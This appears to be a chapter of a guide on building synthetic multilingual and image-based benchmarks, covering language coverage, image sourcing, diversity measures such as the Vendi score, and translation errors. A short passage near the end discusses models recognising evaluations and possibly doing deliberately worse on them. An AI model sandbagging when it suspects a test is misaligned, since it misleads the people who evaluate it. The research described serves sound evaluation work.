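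A Lithuanian graduation exam contains what Lithuanian schools expect their students to know, which a generator can only imitate, and nobody had to describe it in a meta prompt. But the team could only use exams that already existed. Exams don't include everyday requests like the one about the year-end party, and some languages have far fewer usable exams online than others.

### Why a count of languages is a weak measure

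*Kaleidoscope* covers 18 languages and 14 subjects, but eight of the languages have questions in only one subject. The benchmark has questions for 91 (36%) of the 252 possible combinations of language and subject.

| Language | Questions | With images | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 2,000 | 1,000 | 11 |
| Serbian | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Arabic | 382 | 191 | 10 |
| Telugu | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
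| Nepali | 126 | 126 | 1 |

Each of these adds one to the language count, but the Nepali questions can barely distinguish two models, because the standard error for a model that gets half of them right is about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for Portuguese. Arabic has the opposite problem to Serbian, with ten subjects but only about 38 questions in each.

Differences in subject mix also distort comparisons between languages. Models did best in Lithuanian, ahead of English and Spanish, although Lithuanian has much less digital text. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because the Lithuanian questions all come from graduation exams and lean toward the humanities and social sciences. Across the benchmark, the best models averaged 83.7% in those fields and 59.2% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

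The institutes' exercise, which covered ten languages, has similar gaps. The Canadian team translated only about 150 of the 699 prompts into Cantonese, and none of those that test resistance to jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% in Mandarin. Unless the scoring accounts for the language of the response, such a model can do well on a Cantonese test while writing hardly any Cantonese.

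A count of languages also doesn't show how different they are. Adding Norwegian to a set that already has Danish and Swedish raises the count by one, and so does adding Telugu, which would be the set's first Dravidian language and bring a new script. Nor does the count distinguish prompts translated into 20 languages from prompts collected in 20 languages, although the translated prompts repeat the same, mostly English, topics in every language.

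A grid of languages against tasks would be far more informative than a single number. Each cell should give the number of items, the country they were written for, how they were produced and how many native speakers checked them.

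## Pairing images with questions

Adding an image to an item introduces two more possible errors. The image may not show what the question is about, or the reference answer may not match the image. How likely each error is depends on where the image comes from. A developer can reuse images from an existing dataset, collect new photographs, or generate images from written descriptions with a text-to-image model.

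### Where the images come from

Suppose the railway company needs a hundred more photographs of departure boards to test its travel assistant. An existing dataset of station photographs is the quickest source, because someone has already sorted the pictures and settled the licence. But the developers of the target models may have trained on the same pictures, and the company can only use what the dataset's makers collected. *IndicVisionBench* (Faraz, Akash and colleagues, 2025) describes existing image benchmarks as heavily Western-centric, so the dataset may have many boards from Zurich and none from Dar es Salaam.

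New photographs can fill that gap, but collecting them is slow. Faraz and colleagues asked volunteers for pictures of Indian life taken on their own devices and got 615 usable ones, too few for several regions and topics. Experts on local culture then searched Google for openly licensed images, aiming for about 100 per state or territory, and added 3,502. About 85% of the collection was therefore already on the web, where a target model's developer could also have found it.

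A text-to-image model can draw a departure board for any station, in any language and with any delay, but the reference answer then comes from the written description instead of the picture. If the description lists the Porto train at 14:50 and the drawn board shows 14:05, a target model that reads the board correctly gets no credit.

### New photographs: MMBench-Live

MMBench is a multiple-choice test for vision-language models, with 20 kinds of task ranging from reading signs to guessing someone's profession. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a new edition of the test from recent web images.

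The system first describes each task, giving its purpose, some example questions and a list of visual patterns. These patterns are features that recur in the old images but aren't in the task's definition. For example, questions about spatial relations often use maps. To find the patterns, a vision-language model looks through a sample of old items for recurring content, styles, writing, spatial layouts and demands for outside knowledge, and a language model merges the results.

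The system then searches for images. Depending on the task, it crawls particular websites, takes recent uploads from Flickr, or runs a Google image search limited to the past year. A screening model checks the first ten results of each query and outputs a reason for each rejection. If at least seven results suit the task, the system keeps the query. Otherwise a language model rewrites the query using those reasons, and the system tries again, for up to three rounds. For example, a search for "compass directions" might return photographs of brass compasses, and the language model might rewrite the query to target labelled maps of regions. If no query passes, the system uses the last one anyway, but the screening model must still accept each picture individually.

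GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash then write candidate questions for each image, and the system picks the best one using model comparison and some fixed rules. Every item includes a solution plan, which is a list of steps that software tools can carry out on the image. For a question about toy cars, the plan might be to find all the cars, get the colour of each one and compare their positions.

In the last step, separate tools carry out the plan. They detect objects, estimate depth, recognise attributes such as colour, and read text. They return their findings as text, such as the coordinates of a box and the word "orange". The verifier, a language model that is not given the image, works out its own answer to the question from these findings. The system keeps the item only if that answer matches the stored one.

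A blind verifier is less likely than a model that sees the picture to repeat the generator's mistake, because it has to work from separately produced evidence. The separation isn't complete, since the tools also process the image and can misread it. The verifier can also guess the answer if the question's wording gives it away, whatever the tools report, so this step can't catch items that don't need their image.

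The published examples contain another leak. The generator sees the title of the web page that an image came from, and some solution plans rely on it, but a target model gets only the picture. One question asks how many glass bottles are in the picture. The plan adds three, three and two, then uses "8 Pack" in the title to confirm the total of eight. If one bottle were hidden behind another, the title would still support eight, and a model that correctly counted the seven visible bottles would be marked wrong.

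In six of the 20 examples from the main version, the letter for the correct option in the plan also differs from the stored one. For a photograph of the Louvre, for instance, the plan ends with B, while the stored answer is D, which is still the Louvre. The system probably shuffled the options after writing the plan. This doesn't harm the scores, but it would confuse anyone who used the plans to audit the items.

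The resulting test has about 5,900 items. People verified the answers for a random 10% of the images in each task, three times with separate samples, and found 96.06% correct on average. This figure covers only the final answers, not the plans. At that error rate, roughly 230 answers in the whole set would be wrong. That is far more than the three or four items separating the two best models that Liu and colleagues tested, which scored 83.10% and 83.04%.

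One of the faulty items shows how a mistake gets through. It has about 20 toy cars in a grid rotated by roughly 45 degrees. The tools found the cars and got the colours right, but the verifier concluded that a yellow car and an orange car were on the same diagonal, when they were actually in the same row of the tilted grid. The tools had found no support for the other three options, so the item may not have a correct answer.

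An update costs about $30, or half a cent per item, and takes one to two hours. Writing the questions and answers accounts for about 60% of the cost. Like the prices of the text-only sets, the $30 presumably leaves out human checking.

The price is low enough for a developer to replace the test every month, and recent images make it less likely that target models have already seen the items. But the system can only renew the test it started from. The new questions about spatial relations use 36 relation labels, compared with 18 in MMBench. Compass directions are still the most common because the system deliberately looked for more maps, so if MMBench has too many maps, every later edition will too.

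### Adding local knowledge to photographs

The MMBench-Live pipeline doesn't require anyone to know what a picture shows. This works for toy cars, but a generator may well not recognise a regional dish or a village festival. *IndicVisionBench* therefore had people write keywords for each image first. A vision-language model expanded the keywords into a detailed English caption, and Gemini models used the caption to write six questions. Human reviewers then corrected the questions and answers.

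One of the six questions contains a false assumption, which the target model should reject. For example, the question might be "Which Tamil festival is this?" for a picture of a Punjabi festival. On the English versions of these questions, the best model scored 5.79 out of 10, compared with 9.30 on long-answer questions. A generator that can't identify the festival can't write such a question on purpose, though it may write one by accident.

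Faraz and colleagues translated some of the questions into the main language of the picture's region, which shows, for example, how a model handles Tamil questions about Tamil life. They translated the questions for another 106 images into all ten Indian languages in the test, which allows comparisons between languages on the same images.

### Generated images: ContraSense

Photographs mostly show ordinary scenes, so the answers to many questions about them are easy to guess. Camels tend to stand in deserts, so a model can say where the camel in a picture is without using the image. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) built the ContraSense benchmark from scenes that break such expectations, such as a boat in a bathroom, a black banana, and a cat taller than the surrounding buildings. Few photographs of such scenes exist, so generated images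 are the natural choice.

This process reverses the order used in MMBench-Live. A language model first writes an image caption and six multiple-choice questions about the objects, their colours, number and positions, and what is strange about the scene. A text-to-image model then generates the image from the caption. When the language model chose both objects in a scene, it kept choosing the same few, so Lin and colleagues picked one of the two at random from a list of 240.

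This produced 18,000 image-caption pairs. Five people reviewed them, correcting some and removing others, which left 4,698 items. The share kept is unclear because Lin and colleagues count image-caption pairs before the review and "QA samples" after it. Their scoring formula treats a sample as one image with all six questions, which would mean 26% of the pairs were kept. If a sample is a single question, the 4,698 samples are equivalent to 783 full sets of six, or about 4% of the pairs.

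Some faults were in the text. Some questions gave away their own answers, such as one that asked for the colour of "the green tiger". Others had more than one correct option or didn't make clear which object they meant. The reviewers also removed questions that a reader could answer by logic alone.

The images also had faults, most often that they didn't fully match their captions. This is especially harmful here because the scenes are unusual by design, and a text-to-image model has probably seen thousands of yellow bananas for every black one. If it draws a yellow banana when the caption calls for a black one, the stored answer is still "black", so a model that looks carefully fails the item even though the benchmark is meant to test careful looking. The reviewers also dropped images in which the object in question was too small or wasn't the main subject.

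After this review, human participants answered 96.04% of the questions correctly, so few broken items can be left. The best model reached only about 60%. This gap is good evidence that the models relied on expectations, but weak evidence of how they would do on ordinary photographs, where those expectations are usually right. The review also offsets much of the savings from generating images, since people had to look at 18,000 pictures to get at most 4,698 items.

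### AyaVisionBench: one set of images in 23 languages

AyaVisionBench, the test set that Dash and colleagues built for their Aya Vision models, pairs existing images with new questions in 23 languages. It has nine types of task with 15 images each, for 135 items per language and 3,105 in total.

The images come from The Cauldron, a collection of 50 vision datasets. Dash and colleagues took images only from the test portions of those datasets, so that their own models hadn't seen them in training. Other developers' models may still have trained on the images.

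A model wrote a question for each image, and people reviewed whether each question was clear, relevant and dependent on the image. The annotators who checked the machine translations into the other 22 languages also wrote reference answers for questions with a definite answer. In one Turkish item, the image is a table of magazine sales, the question is what August sales will be if the same percentage drop continues, and the reference answer is 256.

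The main text of the Aya Vision paper gives the number of task types as nine but lists ten. It names text recognition, document understanding and text transcription separately, and leaves out tables. The Cauldron's own list, in *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024), settles the matter. It treats those three as a single category and has another for tables, so the nine types are:

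- general questions about pictures
- captioning
- text recognition, documents and transcription
- charts and figures
- tables
- reasoning, logic and mathematics
- textbook questions
- differences between two images
- turning screenshots into code

The Turkish item supports this reading because its image comes from a dataset in The Cauldron's tables category. The Hugging Face page *Aya Models*, which lists the benchmark for download, also gives the number as nine.

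These labels describe where an image came from, and the new question may involve a different task. One Chinese item pairs an image from The Cauldron's captioning category with a question about which cultural tradition people might be celebrating in the place seen through a car window.

Fifteen items are also too few to draw conclusions about a single type of task. For a model that succeeds on half of them, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. Testing in 23 languages doesn't reduce this error much, because every language uses the same 135 pictures. A model that can't read a particular chart will probably fail that item in all 23 languages.

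### When the writing in the image stays in English

Five of the nine task types (documents, charts, tables, textbook figures and screenshots) usually involve images that contain text. One English item in AyaVisionBench shows a chart of leaf shapes and asks which terms in the image fit a newly discovered plant. The reference answer is "cuneate, oblique". If the question is in Korean and the chart is still in English, the target model has to match a Korean description to an English botanical term. The developer also has to decide whether the correct answer is the English word or its Korean equivalent.

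In *PISA-Bench*, Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with 122 questions from the PISA tests, which the OECD gives to 15-year-olds in over eighty countries. They translated the questions and answer options from English into five languages but kept the images in English, so that every language would have the same pictures. They had found that models translated the images badly, with wrong unit conversions, invented descriptions and missing information.

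However, when the picture has English labels, the German version of an item requires the model to read two languages instead of one. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, scored 69.4% in English and 58.2% in German. The English labels, the model's weaker German and faulty translations could each explain part of that gap, and so could chance, since each score has a standard error of over four points. Haller and colleagues plan to take the images from the official PISA tests in each language instead, where professionals have already translated the labels.

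In *PM4Bench*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2025) go further by printing the question itself in the image. Their benchmark covers ten languages, and its largest part is a set of 1,730 college-level multiple-choice questions. In the "traditional" setting, the model receives the question as text and the figure as an image. In the "vision" setting, it receives a screenshot of a web page containing the question, the options and the figure, with the same layout and fonts in every language. Two native speakers revised each translated question, but the figures kept their English labels.

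Gao and colleagues argue that the labels make little difference. When they removed every question whose figure contained English, 399 of the 1,730 remained, and their main findings held. This supports the broad findings but doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The remaining questions may also differ in subject, since figures with only formulas or symbols counted as free of English. A better test would translate the labels in the same figures and compare the scores.

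Printing the question into the image had a much clearer effect. These are GPT-4o's scores on the college-level questions:

| Language | Question as text | Question in the image |
|---|---|---|
| English | 39.9% | 38.2% |
| Hungarian | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| Chinese | 31.2% | 24.1% |
| Thai | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| Arabic | 37.6% | 24.7% |

GPT-4o did almost as well in Arabic as in English when the question was given as text, but 13.5 points worse when the question was in the image. The questions and figures were the same, so the added difficulty was reading Arabic from a picture. For nine of the 11 models, scores varied more between languages when the question was in the image. On another part of the benchmark, where each question comes with several images, InternVL2.5-78B transcribed 93% of the English pages without a mistake but none of the Arabic ones. Its Arabic score there fell from 45 to 14 out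 of 100 when the question was moved into the image. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones very likely read Arabic and Thai better.

A developer who reports a single "Arabic" score from such a test can't tell whether errors come from poor reading or poor reasoning. Gao and colleagues avoid this by reporting scores for both settings and a separate score for transcribing the text.

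The best language for the text in an image depends on what the developer wants to know. A Japanese tourist in Lisbon will photograph a Portuguese menu and ask about it in Japanese, so a test for travellers should include mixed-language items. In a test that compares languages, the text in the image should be in the same language as the question. If the developer has the data or code behind a chart, table or screenshot, a program can redraw it with translated labels. Photographs of signs and documents are harder to convert, so local originals are a better choice. For their text-recognition items, for example, Faraz and colleagues used 876 scanned pages in ten Indian languages from Wikisource, a free online library where volunteers had already checked the transcriptions.

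## Measuring diversity and gaps in coverage

A developer can vary every attribute in a meta prompt and still get items that mostly repeat one another. Diversity measures detect this by comparing the items with each other. A coverage audit compares them with a list of what the test should contain, or with real users' prompts.

### Why a generator repeats itself

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible responses to its instructions and samples one. Separate calls share no context, so earlier outputs don't affect later ones. If a generator has a 5% chance of responding to a meta prompt with a particular question, 200 separate calls will produce that question about ten times, whereas a person writing 200 questions would notice the first repeat.

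In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) had GPT-5 mini write five exam questions on introductory biology and computer science, cleared the conversation, and repeated this 200 times. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The rate was 8.4% for creative-writing prompts and 4% for sustainable packaging ideas, so it depends heavily on the subject. Introductory courses probably offer fewer things to ask about.

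The repetition is much worse when the request is vaguer. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four small, current models, using five versions of the request "write a story". The word "lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of the stories, and 88.3% contain at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara. "Elias" appears about 900 times as often as in contemporary English novels. In the published training data of OLMo 3, one of the four models, only 3.8% of the stories from the later stages of training contain any of the 11 words. A developer therefore can't predict which words a generator will overuse from what people write, and has to look for them in the output.

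No developer would use a meta prompt that bare, but every combination of attributes leaves some details unspecified, and the generator may fill them in with the same stock choices. For example, if asked for a reading-comprehension item about an unusual job, it could easily write about a lighthouse keeper.

Adding a second generator helps less than one might hope, because different models often give similar responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 real open-ended requests to 25 models, repeating each request 50 times per model. They compared the responses by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to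 0.82. Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Random pairs of responses had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a fair baseline. Fifty people's descriptions of the same phone case would also score well above 0.2, because they would all mention the phone and the case. The river is stronger evidence, since the request doesn't require one. With the setting for randomness in word choice doubled and the least likely words excluded, 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

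These preferences seem to form early in training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found them in base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. When the prompt began like a helpful assistant's reply, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used a river in 87% of its metaphors about time. Fine-tuning on a single food metaphor for each topic didn't make the model use food instead. A differently fine-tuned version of the same model may therefore write much the same items.

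### Giving the generator a memory

Dynamic Context Evolution, the system that Lingo and Chhajer propose, has three parts:

- An obviousness filter. The generator estimates how likely another model would be to produce the same idea, and the system discards ideas with an estimate of 10% or more.
- A memory. The system stores an embedding of every accepted item and rejects a new item if its similarity to any stored one exceeds 0.85.
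- A changing prompt. Before each batch, a program lists the ten latest items and five from the most crowded areas as things to avoid, and points out categories with few items. It also adds one of four rotating instructions, such as to invert an assumption that recent items share.

In the exam-question run, near-duplicates fell from 34% to zero, and the system kept 919 of 1,000 questions. Across three runs of each method on packaging ideas, the average rate fell from 5.6% to zero. The system costs about $0.50 per 1,000 candidates.

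The zero near-duplicate rate is less impressive than it looks because Lingo and Chhajer count items as near-duplicates when their similarity exceeds 0.85, and the memory rejects those same items. Any system with that filter will score zero, as the filter did on its own. The rate also depends heavily on the embedding model. When they measured one set of packaging ideas with a different model, the rate for plain prompting was 0.8% instead of 4%.

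A better argument for the full system is that it steers the generator toward new subjects as well as deleting copies. A clustering program found 18 groups of ideas in the full system's output, compared with nine when the system only deleted copies. However, the figure of nine comes from a single run, and the counts depend on the program's settings. When the minimum group size was three ideas, plain prompting produced more groups than the full system.

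The memory and the changing prompt look worth copying when writing tests, but the obviousness filter could do harm. In one set of 1,000 packaging ideas generated with a plain prompt, it would have removed 852, and 826 of those weren't near-duplicates of earlier ideas. That may suit a packaging designer who wants only unusual ideas, but a test of general capability should include obvious requests because people make them most often.

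### Four measures and their blind spots

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The train to Porto and the train to Lisbon" has nine words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.67. The ratio needs no language model, but it treats a paraphrase as variety, and it falls as texts get longer because common words recur. It's also a poor way to compare languages, since a language that adds many endings to its words has a larger number of different forms.

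Xu and colleagues applied this measure to texts that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote in Bemba, a language of Zambia, and Aymara, a language of the Andes. Each model wrote 200 texts per language, from a meta prompt that asked for varied topics, styles and lengths. The texts from all three models had less varied vocabulary than the human texts in FLORES-200, a translation benchmark. FLORES-200 consists of single sentences, so the difference in length could explain part of the gap.

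It can't explain the worst texts. Xu and colleagues call a text degenerate if it has at least ten repeating four-word sequences. This was true of 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. In English, all three models wrote varied texts. Newer models probably write better Bemba, but a developer who can't read the language needs a check like this to notice if one item in five keeps repeating the same phrases.

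A ratio for each text doesn't show whether two texts resemble each other, and 200 copies of one lively paragraph would score well. Xu and colleagues therefore devised chrF@K. It builds on chrF, which scores two texts from 0 to 100 by the short character sequences they share. For each text $s_i$, chrF@K averages the scores with the $K$ most similar other texts, a group written here as $T_K(i)$, and then averages over all $N$ texts:

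$$\text{chrF@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s_j \in T_K(i)}\text{chrF}(s_i, s_j)$$

A lower score means a more varied set. With $K=5$, the Bemba texts scored 35.8 for Gemini, 37.8 for GPT-4.1 and 38.6 for Claude. Each model's texts overlapped more with one another than with the other models' texts. Claude had the most varied vocabulary within its texts but the most overlap between them, so the two measures would rank the generators differently. Xu and colleagues recommend generating about four times as many texts as needed and keeping the least similar, which also reduces self-bias.

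Because chrF@K does not measure meaning, it misses items that ask the same thing in different words and shows almost no overlap between an item and its translation into another script. Averaging over several neighbours can also hide duplicates. Suppose a set contains 100 distinct texts, each appearing twice, and unrelated texts have a chrF of 30. With $K=5$, each text has one neighbour at 100 and four at 30, so the score is only 44 even though half the set is redundant, compared with 100 at $K=1$.

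Embeddings can catch paraphrases. The most common measure that uses them is mean pairwise distance, the average of one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of items:

$$\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of item $i$. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) points out that average-based measures become less sensitive as diversity grows. If a large set is split evenly among $m$ kinds of item, with a distance of 0 within each kind and 1 between kinds, the mean distance is about $1-1/m$. This is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.98 for fifty and 0.99 for a hundred, so doubling the number of kinds in an already varied test barely changes the result.

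### The Vendi score, worked through

The Vendi score gives the effective number of different items in a set. In the example above it rises from 50 to 100. To calculate it, the developer fills an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with the similarity of every pair of items, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. (This $K$ has nothing to do with the $K$ in chrF@K.) The next step is to find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, which are never negative and add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy, a measure of how evenly the total of 1 is spread over them:

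$$\text{VS} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

Suppose four prompts form two identical pairs, and the two pairs have nothing in common. The matrix is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each block of ones has eigenvalues 2 and 0. Dividing by four gives ½, ½, 0 and 0 for the whole matrix. Zeros add nothing to the entropy, so

$$\text{VS} = \exp\bigl(-\tfrac12\ln\tfrac12-\tfrac12\ln\tfrac12\bigr)=\exp(\ln 2)=2.$$

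The four prompts are two pairs of duplicates, so they count as two. When prompts are either identical or completely dissimilar, each nonzero eigenvalue is one distinct prompt's share of the set. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) develops this connection into a theorem. Three copies of one prompt and one copy of another have eigenvalues of ¾ and ¼ and score 1.75, because the set is less balanced. If the prompts in each pair have a similarity of 0.8 instead of being identical, the score is 2.77.

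The measure also works for items with images, as long as the similarity function compares both the text and the image. A measure based on text alone would treat "What is unusual here?" as one repeated item even if it came with 50 different pictures. Friedman and Dieng show that two similarity functions can be averaged, so a developer could average text similarity and image similarity. If a test asks the same two unrelated questions about each of two unrelated pictures, its four items score 2 using text similarity alone, 2 using image similarity alone and 2.83 using the average.

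A bad test can still have a high Vendi score. Four strings of random letters could score close to 4, which is why Friedman and Dieng say to use the score alongside a measure of quality. If similarity is the cosine between embeddings of 384 numbers each, the score also can't exceed 384, even for 5,000 entirely different items. The result depends on the embedding model too. An item and its translation would count as two different items under a model that groups texts by language, but as nearly the same under one that ignores language.

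In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 English sentences from Wikipedia. They varied the number of topics, the balance between topics, and how unrelated the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly by diversity. Graph entropy, which treats the items as a network, did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all, although how badly it did depended on the embedding model.

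These results are a good reason to prefer the Vendi score or graph entropy for English text, but they don't show how well either works in Bemba, where the embeddings may be poor. A crude check for repeated word sequences may be more dependable in that case.

### Auditing coverage with a grid

A set can score well on all of these measures and still have gaps, as with the twelve-item railway test that came out entirely in Portuguese. The developer has to count the items against a list to find the gaps.

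Suppose the railway company has expanded its travel-assistant test to 303 items and counts them by language, task and image type:

| Task | Image type | Portuguese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures | Photograph | 30 | 28 |
| Departures | Screenshot | 30 | 4 |
| Fares | None | 30 | 31 |
| Fares | Photograph | 29 | 30 |
| Complaints | None | 31 | 30 |
| Complaints | Photograph | 30 | 0 |

The set has no Swahili complaints with a photograph and only four Swahili items with a screenshot. Separate counts for language, task and image type would have hidden both gaps, because each language has over 120 items, each task has over 90, and every image type appears in both languages.

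The grid leaves out combinations that the company doesn't need, such as reading a departure board without an image. The company should choose these exclusions before generating anything, so that it can't later mistake an accidental gap for a deliberate one. It also needs to set a minimum number of items per cell. With 25 items, the standard error of a cell's score can be as high as 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop in one cell but not to distinguish two similar models.

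The labels should come from reading the finished items, since the meta prompt records only what the company requested. An audit based on the settings would miss that the generator wrote Bengali when the language was set to Assamese. The company should also define a fixed set of categories itself. In a packaging run of Dynamic Context Evolution, the generator made up 707 different category labels for at most 1,000 ideas, so many that almost every category looks like a gap.

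A cell's raw count can also overstate its diversity. For example, the 30 Portuguese fare questions without images might have a Vendi score of 19, while the 31 Swahili ones score 6. The Swahili questions may be variations on a few originals, or the embedding model may handle Swahili badly. Someone who reads Swahili could tell which in a few minutes by looking at the most similar pairs.

### Comparing the set with real prompts

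A grid depends on the developer's idea of what people ask, and logs of real prompts can correct that idea. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 35,000 English requests from the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat. About a quarter had a single correct answer or a narrow range of correct answers, and the other 26,070 were open-ended. Of the open-ended requests, 58.0% asked for creative content, 23.6% for an explanation of a concept, 23.5% for help learning a skill and 15.2% for ideas. These percentages overlap because a request could belong to several categories.

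To use these shares, a developer can have one model label both the real and the generated prompts, then compare the percentages. If only 3% of the generated items ask for an explanation, the attribute lists need revising. The shares don't have to match exactly, because a rare request can still be important. The developer can write equal numbers of items for every category, then weight each category's score by its share of real use in the average. Each real request should then count toward only one category, or the weights will add up to more than 1.

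A comparison by category won't catch differences within a category. Friedman and Dieng describe two measures from image generation, precision and recall, that could help. Applied to prompts, recall would be the share of real prompts that have a generated one close by in the embedding space, and precision would be the share of generated prompts that have a real one close by. The real prompts with no generated neighbour are the most useful output, because reading them shows the developer what to add.

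Logs also have gaps. The WildChat sample contains only single English requests of 15 to 200 characters, so it can't show what Swahili speakers ask or what people do with photographs. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, sorted political prompts from public logs into 54 cells by topic, purpose and the user's stance, and only seven cells had more than 50 prompts. Just four prompts were about Iran's conflict with the US and Israel, which is more recent than the logs. Generated prompts can fill the sparse cells, but there are few real prompts to compare them with.

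### Whether models can tell generated prompts from real ones

Prompts can cover the right subjects and still not sound like anything a person would type. A target model that recognises a test might try harder than usual or deliberately do worse. A simple check is to show a model one real and one generated prompt in random order and ask which is real. *Fence* (2026), a paper on small guardrail models, includes an instruction for this kind of comparison, which requires the model to judge by the language alone and not to treat mistakes as a sign of synthetic text. If the model is right about half the time, it can't tell the two apart.

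Chalkidis ran a similar comparison with 120 sets of three political prompts. Each set had one prompt from chat logs, one made by inserting a topic into a fixed template, and one that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing 20 real examples. Three people and three models ranked the prompts in each set by how likely a real person would be to type them, with ties allowed.

| Share of first places | Real | Template | Generated |
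|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.2% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Models | 39.5% | 15.5% | 45.0% |

The generated prompts did about as well as the real ones. But the human raters didn't agree much with each other, which tends to bring averages closer together, so the near-tie in their rankings is weaker evidence than it looks. The model raters agreed far more, and they ranked templates well behind. The rankings also didn't penalise some generated prompts for referring to "the war" without naming it, even though the instructions required a prompt that made sense on its own.

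The wording of the prompts also affected the results. On supposedly neutral requests for information about climate change, GPT-5.4 mini's answers leaned toward urgency by 1.63 points with templates and 0.39 with generated prompts, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The template phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response" sounds like a leading question, which is a more likely cause of the difference than the model recognising a test.

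However, models can recognise tests in general. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. They report the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did better than its predecessors.

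These figures don't isolate the effect of synthetic prompts, because the transcripts include the models' responses. Long coding sessions made up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the evaluations, so judges may have recognised some transcripts by their format. All the judges tended to rate transcripts with Claude's responses as more realistic. *EvalDetectBench* also doesn't measure whether recognising a test changes a model's score on ordinary capability items.

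Reusing real conversations largely avoids the problem of models suspecting a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations from ChatGPT users who allow this use of their data, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next response. The model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. Outside researchers can do something similar with WildChat, which Williams and colleagues found less accurate but still informative for predicting how often a model would misbehave after release.

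## Checking that translated prompts still ask the same question

A translated item normally keeps the reference answer of its English original. If the translation changes the question, that answer can become wrong, even though the text still reads well and the item still fills the right cell of a coverage grid. A target model that answers the translated question correctly is then marked wrong, and the developer may conclude that the model is weak in that language.

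### How a fluent translation breaks an item

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) collects real cases from EU20, a set of five English benchmarks translated into 20 European languages by the translation service DeepL. The benchmarks include GSM8K, ARC (American school science questions) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects).

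| Language | English original | Translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | "Wrong", as a moral judgment | *Faux* ("false") | The item asks about truth instead of morality |
| Slovenian | Feet and cubic feet | Metres and cubic metres | The calculation no longer works |
| Danish | A shorter stopping distance | A shorter time | The item asks about a different quantity |
| French | A boy who has grown breasts | A female patient | A medical symptom becomes normal development |
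| French | 600 to 1450 C.E. | 600 to 1450 B.C.E. | The period moves by about two thousand years |
| Slovenian | Two different answer options | The same text twice | Nobody can choose between them |

For the first three items, the tested model got the English original right and the translation wrong.

Changing a unit in translation doesn't always make the stored answer wrong. In a Romanian mathematics item, a pound of almonds for $10 became a kilogram for $10, and Thellmann and colleagues count this as invalidating the calculation. But if every pound in the item becomes a kilogram, the stored answer is still right, because half a kilogram costs $5, as half a pound did. A Danish law question has a more serious error, giving the size of a piece of land as 200 acres in one place and 200 hectares, about two and a half times as much, in another. Another Danish item sensibly changes "2 miles" to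 "3 km" for Danish readers, but the reference answer still depends on the 2.

Professional translators can also change a question by mistake. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar et al., 2025) re-examined MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems that professionals had translated into ten languages. In one problem, a glass costs $5, but every second glass costs 60% of that. The German version discounts every glass after the first, so four glasses cost $14 instead of $16. Another German problem asks how many girls are in the scouts, while the English original asks how many are not.

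### Faults that were already in the English

A German ARC item mentions "terrestrial plants", which makes no sense in context. The English item has "plants" where it should have "planets", and DeepL translated the error faithfully. A reviewer who sees only the German would blame the translation. A translation can also fix a flaw in the English. The Danish version of another ARC item replaced the clumsy phrase "rate of speed" with the normal Danish word for speed.

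In a more serious case, from MGSM, the English problem gives Adrien a salary 30% higher than Lylah's, but the stored answer of $95,200 is correct only if Lylah's is 30% lower than Adrien's. The correct answer to the problem as written is about $99,077. Peter and colleagues changed 22 of the 250 English questions (8.8%), mostly because they were ambiguous. One, about how long a job would take, didn't specify seconds or minutes.

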